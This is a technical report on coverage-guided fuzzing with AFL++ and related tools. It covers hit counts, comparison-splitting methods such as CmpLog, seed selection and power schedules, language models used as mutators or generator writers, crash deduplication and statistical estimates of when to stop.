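When testers have only the compiled program, AFL++ can't list the edges in advance, so it can't avoid all collisions. AFL++'s *Map density* describes how the fuzzer limits their effect. The fuzzer hashes each block's address, which spreads the numbers more evenly across the map, and rotates the previous number instead of shifting it, so no bit is lost. When several copies of the fuzzer run in parallel, each can use a different hash seed. Two edges that collide in one copy will then probably not collide in another, and that copy can share the inputs it finds.

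### What each part contributes

The whitepaper includes a test of how much each kind of feedback helps. Zalewski fuzzed GNU patch, a utility that applies a list of changes to a file. The list is written in a format called a diff, which the fuzzer had to discover because it started from a dummy text file.

| Feedback | Edges reached | Most advanced input |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting file only) | 163 | |
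| Blind fuzzing, one round | 205 | First 2 bytes of a diff |
| Blind fuzzing, long run | 265 | First 4 bytes of a diff |
| Block coverage | 1,130 | Almost valid diff |
| Edge coverage | 2,070 | Diff with one chunk |
| Edge coverage with hit counts | 2,597 | Diff with four chunks |

Block coverage made the largest difference, reaching over four times as many edges as a long blind run. Edge coverage increased that total by another 83%, and hit counts increased it by a further 25%. Hit counts may have helped produce the four-chunk diff because each additional chunk probably sends the program around a loop again, and plain edge coverage can't record the repetition.

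This was the original author's test of a single program, with one pass over the corpus for each method that used coverage. The gap also depends on the starting file. When Zalewski started from a valid diff and allowed only simple changes that kept its length, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges, while the full method reached 2,040 and still found the only crash.

Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2022) were the first to measure the effect of hit counts on a large set of programs. In *Dissecting american fuzzy lop*, they tested nine of AFL's design choices one at a time using FuzzBench, a Google service that runs fuzzers on a fixed set of programs. Fioraldi's doctoral thesis, *Fuzzing in the 2020s* (2023), gives detailed results. In the main tests, each version of AFL fuzzed 25 programs with known bugs, with up to 20 runs of 23 hours per program. A fuzzer's score on each program is its median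 number of bugs found as a percentage of the best median, and the table shows the average across programs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Change to AFL | Score of standard AFL | Score after the change | Programs where the change was significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore hit counts | 74.36 | 88.09 | 4 |
| Keep only inputs that raise a score | 83.32 | 70.17 | 4 |
| Remove random collisions | 89.44 | 96.52 | 2 |
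| Stop shortening inputs | 88.81 | 99.25 | 5 |

In *Registered Report*, an earlier version of the study, Fioraldi and colleagues had expected hit counts to help especially with finding bugs. But the simpler version of AFL, which ignores hit counts, got a higher average score, though the evidence is mixed. Standard AFL found more bugs on six programs, and two of those differences were statistically significant. The simpler version found more on five, and four of those differences were significant. FuzzBench's *edges report* also ranks the two versions on each program, and there standard AFL does slightly better, with an average rank of 1.48 against 1.52.

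Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that hit counts fill the corpus with inputs that are too similar, so the fuzzer spends time on them instead of reaching new code. The whitepaper's figures make this plausible. AFL's corpus typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. Only 10% to 30% of those inputs are kept because they took a new edge, and the rest because of hit counts.

On a separate set of 22 programs, where FuzzBench measured coverage instead of bugs, standard AFL scored 99.63 and the version without hit counts scored 97.99. Hit counts also helped in the GNU patch test, but the effect here looks much smaller. One likely reason is that FuzzBench supplies starting files and runs for nearly a day, which gives the version without hit counts time to catch up. The study recommends that testers who run several copies of a fuzzer turn hit counts off in one of them.

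The second row of the table supports AFL's policy of keeping anything new. Some fuzzers instead calculate a score, such as one based on how many blocks an input reached and how often they ran, and keep only inputs that raise the score. This can discard an input that made progress in a different direction. The score-only version still did best on four programs. On one PHP target, it was the only version to find bugs, even though its coverage barely grew. According to Fioraldi, this was because the bugs were in code that the starting inputs already reached, while the other versions spent their time exploring.

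Removing collisions had a modest effect. FuzzBench's *collisions report* counts 277 different bugs for standard AFL across all runs and 276 for the version without random collisions, although the number of completed runs varied. The modified version did worse on Wireshark and FFmpeg, two large programs that have more edges than the map has entries. Fioraldi kept the map at its original size, so the unique edge numbers ran out and collisions were concentrated in one area of the code instead of spread across the program. AFL++ avoids this by enlarging the map.

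AFL also uses the coverage map to shorten inputs. It removes pieces of an input and keeps the shorter version if the map stays the same, assuming that nothing important changed. The much higher score without shortening suggests that this is often a poor use of time. In formats such as PDF, almost any deletion breaks the file, so AFL tries many deletions and keeps few. Even a successful deletion can remove data that put the program in an unusual state without changing which edges it took.

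### Comparisons that give no partial credit

If a program compares several bytes in one operation, as in the harder version of the "HI!" example, the fuzzer cannot recognize and keep a partial match. This obstacle is common because many file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, called a magic number, and programs often check all of them at once. Three remedies are common.

LAF-Intel, a set of compiler changes that AFL++ includes, splits the comparison into single bytes:

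```
before:  if the next four bytes are "DATA"

after:   if the next byte is "D"
             if the next byte is "A"
                 if the next byte is "T"
                     if the next byte is "A"
```

Each correct byte now makes the program take a new edge, so the fuzzer can keep that input and work on the next byte. Before splitting a comparison, the compiler rewrites "greater than or equal to" as two simpler checks and handles the sign of a number separately. LAF-Intel can also split calls to functions that compare text, if one of the texts is known when the program is compiled. If testers don't have the source code, AFL++ can get a similar effect by comparing the values byte by byte as the program runs and recording each match in the map.

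libFuzzer's value profile leaves the comparison whole and measures how far apart the two values are. LLVM gives this formula:

`(caller_pc & 4095) | (popcnt(Arg1 ^ Arg2) << 12)`

The first part identifies the comparison by the last 12 bits of its address. In the second part, XOR marks the bits where the two values differ, `popcnt` counts them, and the shift moves the count past the address bits. If a program compares three bytes with "HI!" in one operation, "xyz" differs by nine bits and "HI?" by four. Both inputs take the same edge but produce different results, and libFuzzer treats each new result as new coverage.

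With this formula, the fuzzer also keeps inputs that move further from a match, as long as the distance is new. A four-byte comparison has 33 possible distances, so one comparison can add many inputs to the corpus. LLVM warns that the corpus may grow several times larger and that the extra code can make the tested program up to two times slower. Value profile is off by default.

AFL++'s CmpLog avoids a gradual search by copying the right value into the input. The idea comes from Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019), in *REDQUEEN*, a paper on getting past magic numbers and checksums without slow program analysis. It relies on the fact that programs often compare part of the input directly, with little or no change. The process has four steps:

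1. Replace as many bytes of the input as possible with random ones, without changing its coverage. This makes each part of the input easier to recognise.
2. Run the input and log both values in each comparison.
3. Look for one of the values in the input.
4. Replace it with the other value and run the result.

For instance, if the log shows the program comparing "k7#q" with "DATA", and "k7#q" starts at the thirteenth byte of the input, the fuzzer writes "DATA" there. Passing the comparison this way can take a handful of tries instead of billions.

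REDQUEEN applies the same method to checksums. It finds checks that look like checksum tests and temporarily disables them, then tries to write the correct checksum into any interesting input that results. If it can't, it treats the check as misidentified and turns it back on. This can save testers from finding and disabling the checks themselves.

REDQUEEN logged comparisons by stopping the program at each one, while AFL++'s CmpLog writes the compared values to a table that the fuzzer and program share. AFL++ also rejects random replacements that make the program take more than twice as long to run, which can happen if one of them changes a size field. If AFL++ repeatedly fails to get past a comparison, it tries that comparison less often.

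Fioraldi's thesis compares CmpLog and value profile in fuzzers built with LibAFL. Each configuration ran five times on each of five programs, for 24 hours per run. CmpLog had the best average coverage score at 95.94, followed by the two methods together at 95.03. A baseline with neither scored 94.65, and value profile alone scored 90.13. The baseline was strong because it had a list of constants that the compiler had extracted from the program's comparisons, so it could insert many magic numbers without logging. Value profile's extra inputs apparently hurt coverage more than they helped. With five programs and five runs each, the small differences among the top three don't show which is best.

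The benefit also depends on the target. In the AFL++ paper's tests, only configurations with the REDQUEEN method got far into the code of libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. The method had almost no effect on libxml2, an XML library.

### More detailed signals

A coverage map can hold signals other than edges. AFL++ can accept measurements such as a device's power consumption, and fuzzers for neural networks can record which neurons an input activates. For ordinary programs, AFL++ also offers N-gram coverage, which records the last N blocks instead of the last two. With N set to 4, it did well on libxml2 and the compression library zlib. Another option counts the same edge separately in different function calls, but it runs more slowly and causes more collisions.

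Some bugs depend on the values of variables as well as the route through the code. Fioraldi's thesis describes a fuzzer called InvsCov, which first learns relationships that usually hold between a program's variables, such as one staying smaller than another. It then treats an input that breaks one of these relationships as new, even if the input takes no new edges. In the thesis's experiments, InvsCov found more bugs than fuzzers that used code coverage alone, including some that those fuzzers missed. The bugs it found included two vulnerabilities in a library that OSS-Fuzz was testing every day.

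## Choosing seeds and mutating them

A fuzzer's corpus can grow to thousands of inputs, and the fuzzer can change each of them in a practically unlimited number of ways. Most of these changes don't reach new code. How fast the fuzzer reaches new code therefore depends on the files it starts with, the seed it picks next, how many new inputs it makes from that seed, and which changes it makes.

### The starting files

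A valid file is a good seed because it already passes the format checks that random bytes fail. A file that uses an unusual feature of the format can be even better, because it takes the fuzzer to code that mutation might never reach. According to AFL++'s whitepaper, large files slow the program down and make a mutation less likely to hit the parts that control the format. For example, changing one random byte hits a 100-byte image header 10% of the time in a 1,000-byte file, but 0.1% of the time in a 100,000-byte file.

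Testers often collect many files of the right type and then discard the redundant ones. AFL's tool for this, afl-cmin, runs the program on every file, records the coverage, and keeps a smaller set that together covers everything the full collection did. Finding the smallest such set is a computer science problem called set cover. No known fast method always solves it, so minimisation tools use approximations. A common one is to repeatedly pick the file that adds the most new coverage until the chosen files match the coverage of the full collection.

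Minimisation usually helps, but not always. In *Peeling Off the Cocoon*, Qian, Fang and colleagues (2026) fuzzed eight programs with AFL++, using each set of starting files in ten 24-hour runs. On six of the programs, afl-cmin's set led to more coverage than the full collection. On the database SQLite, the full collection reached 18% more edges. The full collection also found the most bugs overall.

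One reason is that some useful seeds look redundant. Qian and colleagues give the example of a function that checks for the word "hello" one letter at a time and then crashes. They offered afl-cmin three seeds: "abcde", "jello" and an empty file. All three fail at the first letter and so have the same coverage, and afl-cmin kept the empty file because it was the smallest. But "jello" is one letter away from the crash. The researchers ran AFL++ from each seed 30 times, for up to 24 hours per run:

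| Seed | Runs that found the crash | Average time to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| "jello" | 30 | 2 minutes |
| "abcde" | 10 | 9 hours |
| Empty file | 9 | 11 hours |

Their tool, PoCo, looks for such seeds by switching off the checks that block them. With the first letter's check off, "jello" passes the second check and the other two seeds don't, so afl-cmin now keeps it. In two hours per program, PoCo added between 3 and 40 seeds to afl-cmin's selection. Coverage rose on seven of the eight programs, but by less than 1% on each. The extra seeds led to two more bugs than afl-cmin's set did with the same extra time for fuzzing. Running PoCo for 120 hours brought no clear improvement. It spent much of its time on programs that crashed or looped because a check was off.

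### Favoured seeds

The corpus becomes redundant again during a campaign, because a new input often covers everything an older one did and a little more. AFL deals with this by regularly choosing a small favoured set that still covers every known edge. It gives each seed a score that rises with running time and file size, and then goes through the edges:

```
covered  = nothing
favoured = nothing

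for each known edge:
    if edge is not in covered:
        seed = lowest-scoring seed that takes this edge
        add seed to favoured
        add all of seed's edges to covered
```

This is fast but doesn't always give the smallest set. Suppose a small seed A takes edges 1 and 2, a larger seed B takes edges 2 and 3, and the largest, C, takes edges 1 to 4. AFL picks A for edge 1, skips edge 2, which A already covers, then picks B for edge 3 and C for edge 4. It favours all three seeds, although C alone would cover every edge. The favoured set is still usually 5 to 10 times smaller than the corpus.

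AFL keeps the other seeds but skips them most of the time:

| Situation | Chance of skipping a non-favoured seed |
|---|---|
| Some favoured seeds are still waiting for their first round of fuzzing | 99% |
| None are waiting, and this seed has already had a round | 95% |
| None are waiting, and this seed has never had a round | 75% |

AFL++ relies on the favoured set much less than these rates suggest. *RandSet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one-hour campaigns, AFL++ used the favoured set for only 1.6% of its seed choices on FuzzBench programs and 10.2% on 15 other programs. It made the rest by weighted random sampling from the whole corpus. AFL++ returns to the favoured set only after finding a smaller or faster seed for some edge, which becomes rare once coverage levels off.

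Always using the favoured set would not fix this. When Xie and colleagues made AFL++ do so, it reached less coverage on average than the normal version, probably because AFL's algorithm for choosing the set has no randomness and so returns the same few seeds until the corpus changes.

RandSet picks a different small set of seeds each time. It shuffles the corpus, goes through it once, and keeps every seed that covers a frontier block the earlier seeds did not. A frontier block is one that has run but leads to at least one block that hasn't. There are fewer frontier blocks than edges, so the set can be smaller than one chosen to cover edges. It averaged 4% to 6% of the corpus. The fuzzer then mutates the newest seed in the set.

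In 24-hour runs, RandSet increased AFL++'s coverage by an average of 3.6% on 19 FuzzBench programs and 16.6% on the 15 others. Two programs, libxml and the image library stb, account for about three-quarters of the FuzzBench average. On 14 of the 19, the difference was under 3% in either direction. RandSet also triggered 48 known bugs across 17 test programs, compared with 41 for AFL++. Choosing the sets took 1% to 4% of the running time, so even a small gain is probably worth having. CmpLog, which helps AFL++ get past hard comparisons, was switched off in all of these runs, so they don't show how much RandSet adds when it is on.

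### How many inputs to make from each seed

The loop at the start of this report makes one new input from each seed it chooses, but real fuzzers make many. The number of new inputs is called the seed's energy, and the rule that sets it is called the power schedule. In AFL++, energy ranges from 16 to many thousands, according to *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025).

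According to *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018), AFL's original schedule gives more energy to seeds that are small, run quickly and were found late in the campaign. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025) also lists coverage as a factor. None of these factors reflects how often the fuzzer has already exercised the same path, so a campaign can spend most of its time on inputs that the program rejects in the same few ways.

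AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, was the first major attempt to fix this, according to *MobFuzz* (2024), a later paper on power schedules. It models fuzzing as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of moving to any state depends only on the current state. Each state is a path through the program. If mutating a seed on path *i* has a probability *p* of producing an input on path *j*, the fuzzer needs 1/*p* inputs on average to reach path *j*. An ideal schedule would give the seed about that much energy.

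The fuzzer doesn't know these probabilities, so AFLFast uses the rarity of a path as a substitute. Leaving out some details, its main schedule is

energy = the smaller of *c* × 2^*s* / *f* and *M*

Here *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, and *f* is the number of inputs so far that have taken the seed's path. *M* is the maximum energy, and *c* comes from AFL's original score. A seed starts with little energy and gets more each time the fuzzer returns to it, unless its path turns out to be common.

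The table shows two seeds, with *c* and *M* both set to 1,000. The chances of finding a new path are invented for the example.

| | Seed A: a broken image | Seed B: a valid image with a rare colour format |
|---|---|---|
| Times chosen so far (*s*) | 4 | 4 |
| Inputs that took the same path (*f*) | 8,000 | 20 |
| Energy | 1,000 × 16 / 8,000 = 2 | 1,000 × 16 / 20 = 800 |
| Chance that a mutation finds a new path | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
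| New paths expected | 0.0002 | 1.6 |

AFLFast would find an average of one new path for every 501 inputs. If the fuzzer gave each seed 1,000 inputs instead, it would find an average of 2.1 new paths from 2,000 inputs, or one for every 952. The advantage depends on the last assumption, that mutating the rarer seed finds more new paths. That assumption is plausible because the fuzzer has already tried thousands of inputs around seed A, but it won't be true of every program.

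AFLFast also changes which seeds the fuzzer favours. According to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), for each edge it favours the seed it has chosen least often, and breaks ties by taking the one on the rarest path.

AFLFast's schedule can fail when a bug lies just beyond a common path. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) describes a program on which AFLFast matched AFL's progress for an hour and then moved ahead, but found no new paths after 106 minutes. AFL kept finding new paths until it triggered the crash. AFLFast's counts for the common paths had grown so large that it gave seeds on those paths almost no energy. Setting a minimum energy fixed the problem and kept most of the speed.

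Entropic, the schedule that libFuzzer uses by default, gives more energy to seeds that provide more information. It measures information by entropy, which is higher when the result of a mutation is harder to predict. If a share *pᵢ* of a seed's mutated inputs shows behaviour *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Two seeds can produce the same four behaviours over 100 mutated inputs each and still differ in entropy. If 97 of the first seed's inputs show one behaviour and the other three behaviours appear once each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If the second seed's inputs are split evenly among the four behaviours, the entropy is 2 bits. Entropic gives the second seed more energy because the behaviour of its next mutation is harder to predict. AFLFast instead assigns energy according to how rare the seed's own path is.

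AFL++ includes six schedules from AFLFast and adds two of its own. One favours the newest seeds, and the other favours seeds whose edges few other seeds take. The AFL++ paper by Fioraldi and colleagues lists "explore" as the default schedule.

### How AFL++ changes an input

AFL++ mutates a seed in up to three stages. The deterministic stage works through the seed in order, flipping each bit, adding and subtracting small numbers, and writing in values that often cause errors, such as 0 or the largest number that fits. Each resulting input differs from the seed in only one place, which makes it easy to see what caused a crash. But the stage is slow on large files. Flipping every bit of a 100,000-byte file takes 800,000 runs, or about 13 minutes at a thousand runs a second. AFL notes which bytes had no effect on the program's path and skips them for the rest of the stage. This typically saves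 10% to 40% of the runs, and up to 90% on tar archives, which contain a lot of padding.

The second stage, havoc, applies several random changes at once and finds more than the other two stages. Kitsios and colleagues list 32 kinds of change, called mutators. Twenty are small edits, such as flipping a bit or adding a number to a byte, and the other 12 delete, copy, swap or overwrite whole blocks. AFL++ applies between 2 and 16 changes, with smaller numbers more likely, and then runs the program on the result.

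Splicing, the third stage, joins part of one seed to part of another. This can combine features that no single seed has.

Some of the havoc mutators insert words from a dictionary, a list of tokens that have meaning in the input format, such as `SELECT` for a database or `<!DOCTYPE` for XML. Testers can supply the list. AFL can also detect tokens itself by looking for a run of bytes where changing any one byte has the same effect on the program's path, which suggests that the program compares the whole run with a fixed value. The fuzzer combines tokens at random, and coverage feedback keeps the combinations that reach new code. AFL++'s whitepaper reports that this quickly reconstructs much of the grammar of languages such as JavaScript and SQL.

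The table follows one short input, the header of an imaginary image format, through these stages.

| Stage | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | | `w=12;h=8` |
| Deterministic | Flip the last bit of the third byte | `w=02;h=8` |
| Havoc, first change | Add 1 to the last byte of the seed | `w=12;h=9` |
| Havoc, second change | Insert a copy of the block `12` | `w=1212;h=9` |
| Havoc, third change | Insert the dictionary token `;rle` | `w=1212;h=9;rle` |
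| Splicing | Join the front to the back of another seed, `w=5;h=5;pal=3` | `w=1212;h=5;pal=3` |

The fuzzer doesn't run the program on the two intermediate havoc results. If `w=1212;h=9` would have reached new code but the third change breaks it, the fuzzer misses that input. Stacking more changes produces inputs that differ more from the seed, but makes such misses more likely.

### Changes that work well together

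AFL++ normally selects each mutator with a fixed probability, regardless of the target. MOpt, an option in AFL++, adjusts these probabilities during the campaign based on how often each mutator leads to new coverage. MOpt treats the mutators as independent, an assumption that Kitsios and colleagues tested.

Researchers ran AFL++ on 13 FuzzBench programs with exactly two random mutators per input, and counted how many useful inputs came from each of the 1,024 ordered pairs. On the nine programs where their statistical model was valid, some pairs did significantly better or worse than expected from the two mutators' separate results. Taking pairs into account explained 23 percentage points more of the variation for re2, a text-matching library, but almost no more for SQLite. On most programs, a small edit worked best when a block change followed it. On OpenSSL, small edits did best throughout,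 perhaps because block changes easily break its strict formats.

The fuzzer MuoFuzz spends an hour collecting these counts, then picks each mutator with a probability that depends on the one before. It can't make any input that AFL++ couldn't, but it tries the more productive sequences sooner. MuoFuzz typically reached AFL++'s 24-hour coverage after 15 hours. Its final coverage was significantly higher at the 5% level on eight of the 13 programs, though never by more than 4.4%. It also found four bugs that AFL++ missed and missed one that AFL++ found, but the average number of bugs per run did not differ significantly. The training hour slows it down at first, so it suits long campaigns better than short ones.

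### Inputs with rules of their own

All of these mutators treat the input as a string of bytes, which works badly for text with strict syntax. The JSON text `{"a": 1}` has eight bytes, and replacing any of the five punctuation bytes with a different byte makes the text invalid. Longer inputs such as computer programs must follow more rules. A compiler may also reject a program with correct syntax because it uses a variable of the wrong type, and then the compiler stages after type checking never run.

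One solution is to give the fuzzer a description of the format. AFLSmart, the fuzzer from *Smart Greybox Fuzzing*, uses this description to parse a seed into a tree of parts, then mutates the parts instead of the bytes. Parsing takes time, so AFLSmart waits until ordinary mutation stops making progress. It also assigns up to twice the energy to seeds that are at least half valid, because many files that a fuzzer keeps are partly broken, and the mostly valid ones are more likely to get through the tested program's parser after another change.

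AFL++ lets testers add a custom mutator, their own code for changing an input. By default, each havoc step has a 6% chance of calling it. Testers can also add a function that runs after every mutation, for example to correct a checksum or turn a tree of parts back into text. Testers use the same approach for inputs that aren't files, such as computation graphs for machine-learning libraries and timed request traces for model servers.

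Another solution is to write a generator, a program that builds a valid input by making a series of random choices. Zest, a fuzzer for Java programs, takes those choices from a string of bytes that the fuzzer can mutate. Suppose a generator makes lists of numbers, and the first byte sets the length:

| Bytes | Generated input |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 | `[5, 7]` |
| 2, 5, 9 | `[5, 9]` |
| 1, 5, 7 | `[5]` |

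Every string of bytes gives a valid list, so the fuzzer can use its ordinary mutators without breaking the syntax. But as the last row shows, changing an early byte can change the whole input, and the fuzzer may lose whatever made the seed useful.

Some generators are thorough enough to work without feedback. Csmith generates C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, and SQLancer generates database queries that match the tables they refer to. Both have found bugs that ordinary mutation misses, but each took a lot of work to build and suits only one kind of target.

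### Language models as mutators

Language models can generate many file formats, so researchers have tried using them to mutate inputs, but they are slow. AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs a second on a fast target, so if a model takes ten seconds to suggest a mutation, that mutation has to be as useful as 30,000 ordinary ones.

*Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get mutations from a language model without making the fuzzer wait for them. AFL++ queued inputs for the model, which ran on separate hardware, and used its own mutators whenever no suggestion was ready. The model saw up to the first 2,000 bytes of each input as hexadecimal text, along with information about the library under test. The researchers tried prompts with no examples, one example and three examples.

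About 35% of the queries timed out, and no model consistently beat plain AFL++. In four-hour runs with Llama 3.3, the best of the three prompts reached more branches than AFL++ on only five of 26 targets. On SQLite, all three prompts reached 26.9% of branches, compared with 63.3% for AFL++. Their coverage had not grown after the first hour, which suggests the combined system had stalled. The combined system beat AFL++ on the font library FreeType, 40.3% to 38.7%.

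Lu and colleagues used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and current models would probably produce better mutations. But using a model for every mutation would still be worthwhile only if the quality made up for the lower speed, since simpler methods produce thousands of mutations per second.

### Language models as generator writers

A model can instead write a generator once, which then runs at the speed of ordinary code. Vikram and Padhye (2026) tested this in *Fuzzing with Agents?* with a system called Gentoo. It gives a Claude Opus 4.5 agent the source code of a Java library and up to an hour to write a generator. The agent can try its generator in two-minute fuzzing sessions, inspect the inputs and make improvements. Each generator cost $7.54 to $12.84 on average, depending on the configuration.

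In two of the three configurations, the agent also receives reports of which branches its inputs rarely take. In one example, 822 inputs reached a type check in a compiler for ChocoPy, a small version of Python, but only 24 took the branch that leads to more code. To take that branch, a program has to add two lists whose elements have different types. A random generator would seldom produce such a program, but an agent that reads the code can include this case deliberately. The reports improved the generators in 74% of runs, though the configuration without them ended with similar coverage.

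Gentoo's generators reached significantly more branches than human-written ones on four of seven targets in three-hour campaigns. The largest gain was 148%, on a library that decompresses BZip2 files, but the human-written generator there only produced random bytes. On the ChocoPy compiler, where the human-written generator was already good at producing consistent programs, the gain was 2%.

Vikram and Padhye also ran each generator with and without coverage feedback. Feedback increased the coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average, but made no significant difference to Gentoo's. On BZip2, for instance, feedback helped the fuzzer discover the file header and compression tables byte by byte, while Gentoo's generator wrote them correctly from the start. Some feedback had already shaped Gentoo's generators, though, because all three configurations let the agent see fuzzing results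 while writing them. Some of Gentoo's generators also left little for mutation to explore. One for ChocoPy made every function return a simple constant, which kept the types correct but limited the variety of programs.

More complex inputs take longer to run. Excluding one target, Gentoo's generators had a median slowdown of 32% compared with the human-written ones, so each input had to add about one and a half times as much coverage to match them. The coverage results already account for this slowdown because every campaign ran for three hours.

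Speed helped little on the excluded target, the Java bytecode library BCEL, because the inputs were poor. Gentoo's generators ran more than six times as many inputs per second as the human-written generator, but reached 54% fewer branches. The human-written generator used BCEL's own functions to build valid class files. The agents had the source code but never discovered those functions, and their generators built the files byte by byte. Many of these files failed early in the parser.

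## Running a campaign, stopping it and judging the result

A fuzzer can run unattended for days, so testers check a few numbers to see whether it is doing useful work. A low execution rate is often caused by a slow startup, large seeds or a sanitizer. If the speed drops steadily in persistent mode, the target may be leaking memory. Testers also watch the stability value for signs that the target keeps state between inputs.

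Coverage usually rises quickly and then flattens. A flat curve can mean that the fuzzer is stuck at a hard comparison, that only rare inputs reach the remaining code, or that the harness can't reach any more code. *FuzzPilot* (2026), a paper on using a language model to help fuzzers that have stopped making progress, includes an example of the last case. It reports ten four-hour campaigns on cJSON, a small library for reading JSON, five with plain AFL++ and five with the model's help. Nine ended at 269 edges and one at 266. More time or better mutations would have added almost nothing. If several independent runs stop at the same number, the tester should check the harness before changing the fuzzer.

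### From crashes to bugs

A long campaign can leave thousands of crashing inputs, many of them from the same few bugs. Testers reduce them to a list of bugs in three steps:

1. **Reproduce.** The tester runs each saved input again outside the fuzzer. Some crashes don't recur because they depended on timing or on memory left by an earlier input. Some hangs were only slow runs on a busy machine.
2. **Minimise.** A tool deletes pieces of the input and keeps each deletion that leaves the crash in place. The tester should check that it is still the same crash, since a shorter input can trigger a different bug.
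3. **Group.** The tester sorts the remaining inputs by the bug that causes them.

Even the first step can be hard. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes AFL++ campaigns on AI-written utilities and reports that a major difficulty was determining which crashes and hangs were reproducible.

Grouping is where most of the miscounting happens. AFL calls a crash unique if it took an edge that no earlier crash took, or missed an edge that every earlier crash took. This program has one bug but gives two unique crashes:

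```
if the first byte is "a"
    colour = red
else
    colour = blue
crash
```

An input that starts with "a" takes a different edge from one that doesn't, even though both crash in the same place for the same reason. A real program may have hundreds of branches before the faulty code, and each one can cause the same bug to be counted again.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how far off the count can be. They ran AFL and AFLFast on cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes C++ names, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule called unique. They then ran every input on all 812 later versions of the program. If an input stopped crashing the program after a fix, they assigned it to the bug that the fix repaired. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs. Combining many runs inflated the total, but a bug could easily produce 500 "unique"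 crashes within one run.

Stack hashing is the main alternative. When a program crashes, the call stack lists the functions that were running, with the most recent first. The tester compares the top entries, usually three to five, and treats crashes with the same entries as the same bug. Suppose `load` and `save` both call `format`, which corrupts some text. `format` then passes the text to `prepare`, which passes it to `print`, where the program crashes.

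| Entries compared | What the tester sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `print`, `prepare` | Merges this bug with any other that corrupts text before `prepare` |
| 3 | `print`, `prepare`, `format` | Correct |
| 4 | The same, plus `load` or `save` | Counts one bug as two |

No single number of entries is right for every bug. Using three, Klees and colleagues got 595 hashes for the nine cxxfilt bugs, which is far better than AFL's rule but still 66 times too many. Here are five of the nine:

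| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Overcounting wastes time, but shared hashes are arguably worse because they can hide a bug. Only two inputs triggered bug G, and both had the same hashes as crashes from other bugs. A tester who kept one input per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of it. About 16% of all the hashes were shared by crashes from different bugs.

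Grouping crashes by the fix that stops them is more reliable than grouping them by stack hash, but it only works once the bugs are fixed. During a campaign, a reasonable compromise is to use stack hashes to choose which crashes to read first, and to keep the others until the bugs are fixed.

### When to stop

A tester can stop when coverage has been flat for a while, but this doesn't show how likely the fuzzer is to find something if it continues. *STADS* (2018), a paper that compares software testing to discovering species, suggests an estimate from biology and codebreaking called the Good-Turing estimator:

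chance that the next input does something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs run so far and *f*₁ is the number of singletons, which are behaviours that exactly one input has triggered. A behaviour can be a path through the program.

Suppose ten inputs take the paths A, A, B, A, C, B, A, D, A and A. Paths C and D appear once each, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20%. This works because any of the ten inputs could have come last, and it would then have been new only if none of the others took the same path, which is true of two of the ten.

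In an example from *STADS*, the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24. At a thousand inputs a second, the average wait for a new path would have grown from about two and a half minutes to 21 minutes. The tester can set a threshold in advance and stop when the estimate falls to it.

The estimate also gives a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability, assuming that a new vulnerability means a new path. That assumption can fail, because a bug that needs a particular value on a path the fuzzer has already explored won't show up in the count.

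A bigger problem with applying the formula to greybox fuzzers is that it assumes the inputs are independent and the chance of each behaviour stays the same, but a greybox fuzzer changes those chances whenever it adds a seed. When an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it thousands of times. Many of the resulting inputs take the same path, so the path soon stops being a singleton. The new seed also makes nearby paths easier to reach, so the number of singletons can fall just as the chance of a discovery rises. This adaptive bias tends to make the estimate too low, so a tester who relies on it may stop too early.

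Related formulas estimate how much code the fuzzer could ever reach. For one of them, Chao2, the tester divides the campaign into intervals of, say, 15 minutes and counts the code elements covered in exactly one interval (*f*₁) and in exactly two (*f*₂). The formula then adds roughly *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) to the number of elements covered so far. It predicts 100 more elements to find if *f*₁ is 100 and *f*₂ is 50, but only five if *f*₁ is 20 and *f*₂ is 40.

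These predictions are hard to check because nobody knows how much of a large real program is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using programs for which the answer is known. It is a registered report, which researchers publish before they run the experiments, so it has no results. The team planned to generate 100 parsers, averaging 100,000 lines each, with some parts deliberately unreachable. They would fuzz each parser 100 times for at least 24 hours and compare 12 estimators with the true figure. They also planned to vary the length of the intervals on 32 real programs, since a reliable estimate shouldn't depend on that choice.

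Liyanage and colleagues cite earlier work that had already given some reason for doubt, because similar estimates, applied to a different testing problem, changed with how researchers grouped the data. They also cite a more encouraging result, that testers may be able to tell when to stop by waiting until *f*₂ catches up with *f*₁, even though early estimates of reachable coverage can be wrong.

### The cost of the next bug

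Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that twice as many machines can find the same known bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug within the same 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines again. At that rate, finding five more bugs a day would take 32 times as many machines, and finding ten more would take 1,024 times as many. Increasing coverage within the same time also takes exponentially more machines.

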